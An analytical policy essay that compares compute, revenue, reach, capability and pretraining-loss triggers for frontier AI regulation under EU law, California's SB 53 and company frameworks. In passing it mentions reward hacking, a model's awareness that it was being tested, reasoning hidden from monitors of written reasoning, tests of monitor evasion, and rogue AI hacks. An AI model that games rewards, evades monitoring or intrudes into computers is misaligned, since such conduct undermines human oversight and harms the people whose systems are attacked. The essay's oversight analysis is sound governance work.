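Features appear in two of the table's thirteen rows, both in European law. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) use modality to decide which models the basic duties cover. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

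This is a reasonable use of a feature. The guidelines rely on the ability to generate text to separate chatbots from weather models and chess programs, not as a sign of danger. Whether a given model has this ability rarely changes. A developer also knows before training starts what kind of output a model will produce, and can't easily hide it from customers.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria. The first three are about inputs: the number of parameters, which could also count as a technical feature, the training data, and the compute, for which cost, time and energy can substitute. The fourth is modalities. The fifth covers benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy and the tools a model can use. The last two are about reach, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission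 weighs the criteria together, so it doesn't have to act just because a company adds video or a web browser to a model.

The modality criterion also gives biological sequences as an example of a specific type of input or output. The ability to handle them may be a better warning than a general score, which could be low for a hazardous biology model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, similarly set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10²³ operations instead of the 10²⁶ that applied to most models.

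So the criticism that monitoring relies too heavily on features is wrong about the triggers, but it is fairer about public attention. Anthropic and Meta have both presented longer context windows as news in themselves, and headlines still mention window sizes. These are only examples, and the leading companies' recent announcements give a lot of space to benchmark scores. Still, someone who follows AI through headlines may have a very different picture of progress from an official who applies these laws.

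### Why lawmakers chose compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) compares possible triggers by how early they can be known, how hard they are to measure, and whether an outsider can check them. Compute does well on all three. A developer has to budget for it before training starts, there are fairly standard ways to calculate it, and a company that rents out chips may be able to confirm the figure. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is known only after release.

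Some duties make sense only if developers know about them in advance. If a developer learns from a test of the finished model that the law applied all along, it is too late to improve how it handled the training data. European law therefore requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, even if training has not finished.

It also matters whether outside checks are possible. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that many companies didn't comply with an earlier AI law in New York, which let them decide whether it applied to them.

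A large training run is also hard to hide because it needs so many chips. To complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would require a very large data centre. For 10²⁵ operations, it would need about 3,200. These figures assume that each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed.

Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless advised against using compute alone. They preferred to use it as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, partly because more efficient training would make any fixed threshold outdated.

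### What compute now misses

That has already happened to the American threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. Some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

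Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 if even one of its models passed the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but the law's duties concern frontier models. A Claude model below the threshold is not a frontier model under the law, even if it outperforms every model that passed the threshold. Kaplan expects that a company could remain at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. Anthropic has campaigned since June for a threshold of 10²⁵.

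Lowering the threshold would keep it useful for longer, but perhaps not much longer. If efficiency improved threefold a year, developers would need about two years to match today's 10²⁶-operation models with 10²⁵. Some improvements are much faster. Magic's efficient model took roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations, around half as much compute as GPT-3 and about a sixtieth of the European threshold for systemic risk. On the assumptions above, about 50 chips could train it in 90 days, and nobody could find every group of 50 chips.

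backslashN draws a worrying conclusion for international agreements. A proposal called Plan A reasoned that researchers could safely publish improvements in training methods as long as inspectors monitored every group of computers large enough to exploit them. If an unmonitored group can train a dangerous model, publishing the methods is no longer safe.

Compute thresholds also miss many improvements made after the original training. SB 53 counts a developer's later training, including reinforcement learning, but giving a model better tools uses no training compute. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies another company's model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Davidson and colleagues found that teaching a model to use tools usually takes far less than that, so nearly all such changes would fall below the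 guidelines' threshold even when they improve the model a lot.

### Revenue and models that stay inside

Revenue is only nominally a value measure in the table. SB 53 counts the previous calendar year's revenue of the developer and its affiliates from any source, so Google's advertising revenue would be enough to qualify it even if nobody used its AI. The figure has almost no bearing on AI progress, and is used to spare small firms the cost of compliance.

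Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against generic measures of company size, since small organisations such as DeepSeek can build very influential models. Under SB 53, a well-funded start-up that sold nothing last year is exempt from the heavier duties this year, however much compute it uses. This gap is probably narrow at 10²⁶ operations, because few firms with so little revenue can afford such a run. If lawmakers lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵, they would have to consider the revenue test more carefully.

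Measures of reach have a bigger gap for models that companies use only internally. A model with no customers has no registered users, and the AI Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market. SB 53 covers these models better because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

A company's internal models can be substantially stronger than its public ones. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. This 6.9-point gap is nearly three months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year. OpenAI also had an unreleased model that month with a lower pretraining loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

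SB 53 also requires companies to report certain incidents, but this requirement does not cover everything the thresholds miss. Most of the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a model can break into a stranger's computer without triggering a report. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to these early hacks, including one involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers its narrowness a mistake.

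California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad. This seems likely, given how closely New York's thresholds follow California's.

### Has Anthropic passed its own trigger?

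Company frameworks come closer to measuring danger itself. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Uplift trials measure this help directly but are slow, so companies also rely on written tests and expert judgement.

The triggers for automated research are newer and harder to apply. Anthropic's trigger is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra paraphrases it as two conditions. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

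Anthropic said in its share sale documents in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's study of Anthropic, uses the study's results to argue that the company has already met it.

The disagreement is partly about the baseline. METR compared Anthropic with its own past and found that progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Including other developers' models brings the estimate down to 1.4. The date chosen for the start of the new trend matters even more, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows with the figures Anthropic published when it announced Mythos Preview:

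| Start of the new trend | Earlier pace, points a year | Later pace, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The first ratio is just below Anthropic's trigger, and the second is more than twice the trigger. The models were released less than three months apart. The second trend also depends on very few models, so the lower ratio is probably the better guide. But because one analytical choice can change the ratio this much, the trigger needs a rule for making that choice.

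The second condition is ambiguous too. If METR is right about AI's share of the increase, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. On that estimate, Anthropic hasn't reached the threshold if AI must double the pace by itself. But Cotra's wording requires only that the doubled pace be plausibly attributable to AI.

I find Cotra's reading more natural. The trigger includes progress that Anthropic only expects, so a company that thinks it may soon reach a doubled pace is already very close to meeting it. The words "expect" and "plausibly" also suggest that the trigger was meant as an early warning. But the central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and nobody outside the company can check most of the evidence.

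If AI doubled the pace of AI progress, that might well meet Google DeepMind's threshold but would be far too slow to meet OpenAI's speed criterion. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement is either a research agent better than human scientists or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result of AI, but its framework gives no number.

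Any such trigger responds slowly, because it takes time to tell a faster trend from one unusually good model. The period of faster progress that METR identified lasted a year. If the rate of progress doubled at the start of that period, Anthropic had gained an extra year's worth of progress by the time METR reported it.

### A common limit on loss

In November, Pachocki proposed a measure that would give earlier warning. Each developer would commit not to train models beyond a common limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until researchers reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is developing a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

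Loss is useful to monitor because it summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It may also provide warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. At the pace METR calculated for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the slower pace of earlier years, it would take 17 to 28 months. A limit in this range could therefore start to bind very soon.

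One obstacle to a common limit on loss is that companies' losses are not comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. The companies also test on different data. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a published loss of 0.313, so a minimum loss of 0.70 applied to both companies' figures would have forbidden every Claude model.

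Developers could get round this by measuring loss per character on the same text, kept by an outside body so that nobody could train on it. Or each company could have a limit set on its own measurement scale, which would at least show how fast its own models were improving. Mowshowitz considers that good enough to begin with.

Kaplan's reply for Anthropic accepts loss as a research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that it doesn't register reinforcement learning, as these figures from 机器之心 show:

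| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. A model breaches the limit by predicting text too well, so a company near the limit would want a higher loss. Loss usually falls at the end of pretraining, when developers reduce how much the model changes with each batch of data, and a company could, for example, postpone that reduction until after the official measurement. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so a worse figure would do the company little harm.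 By contrast, to lower its score on a general capability index, the company would have to weaken its product or lie about it.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic uses thousands of training environments where this could happen. Kaplan compares four recent Claude models that began their later training from different base models at about the same time. Their scores on an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest.

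This evidence is thin because it covers only four models, the improvement is about 16 per cent, and Kaplan acknowledges that the best-scoring model was also the most aware that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining also has a risk, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan concedes this but expects monitoring models to improve as well.

Lorica also relays the concern that companies could spend the time during a limit finding better training methods, and might then make up for the delay as soon as the limit was lifted.

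Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had also proposed "other measurements", so the two companies' plans are closer than they appear. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a general capability index after training, internal tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how far people remain involved. The index is available later than loss but reflects the effects of reinforcement learning, so each covers a weakness of the other. Neither directly measures hacking or biology capabilities, so a limit based on them would still need separate tests for those dangers.

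Kaplan also wants companies to embed outside evaluators who test unreleased models, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to in some form. Another idea is a short delay between finishing a new internal model and using it for AI research, so that evaluators can test it first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also announced that the company will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. For now, the delay and the proposed limits on loss are voluntary, and any company that promises them can withdraw the promise.
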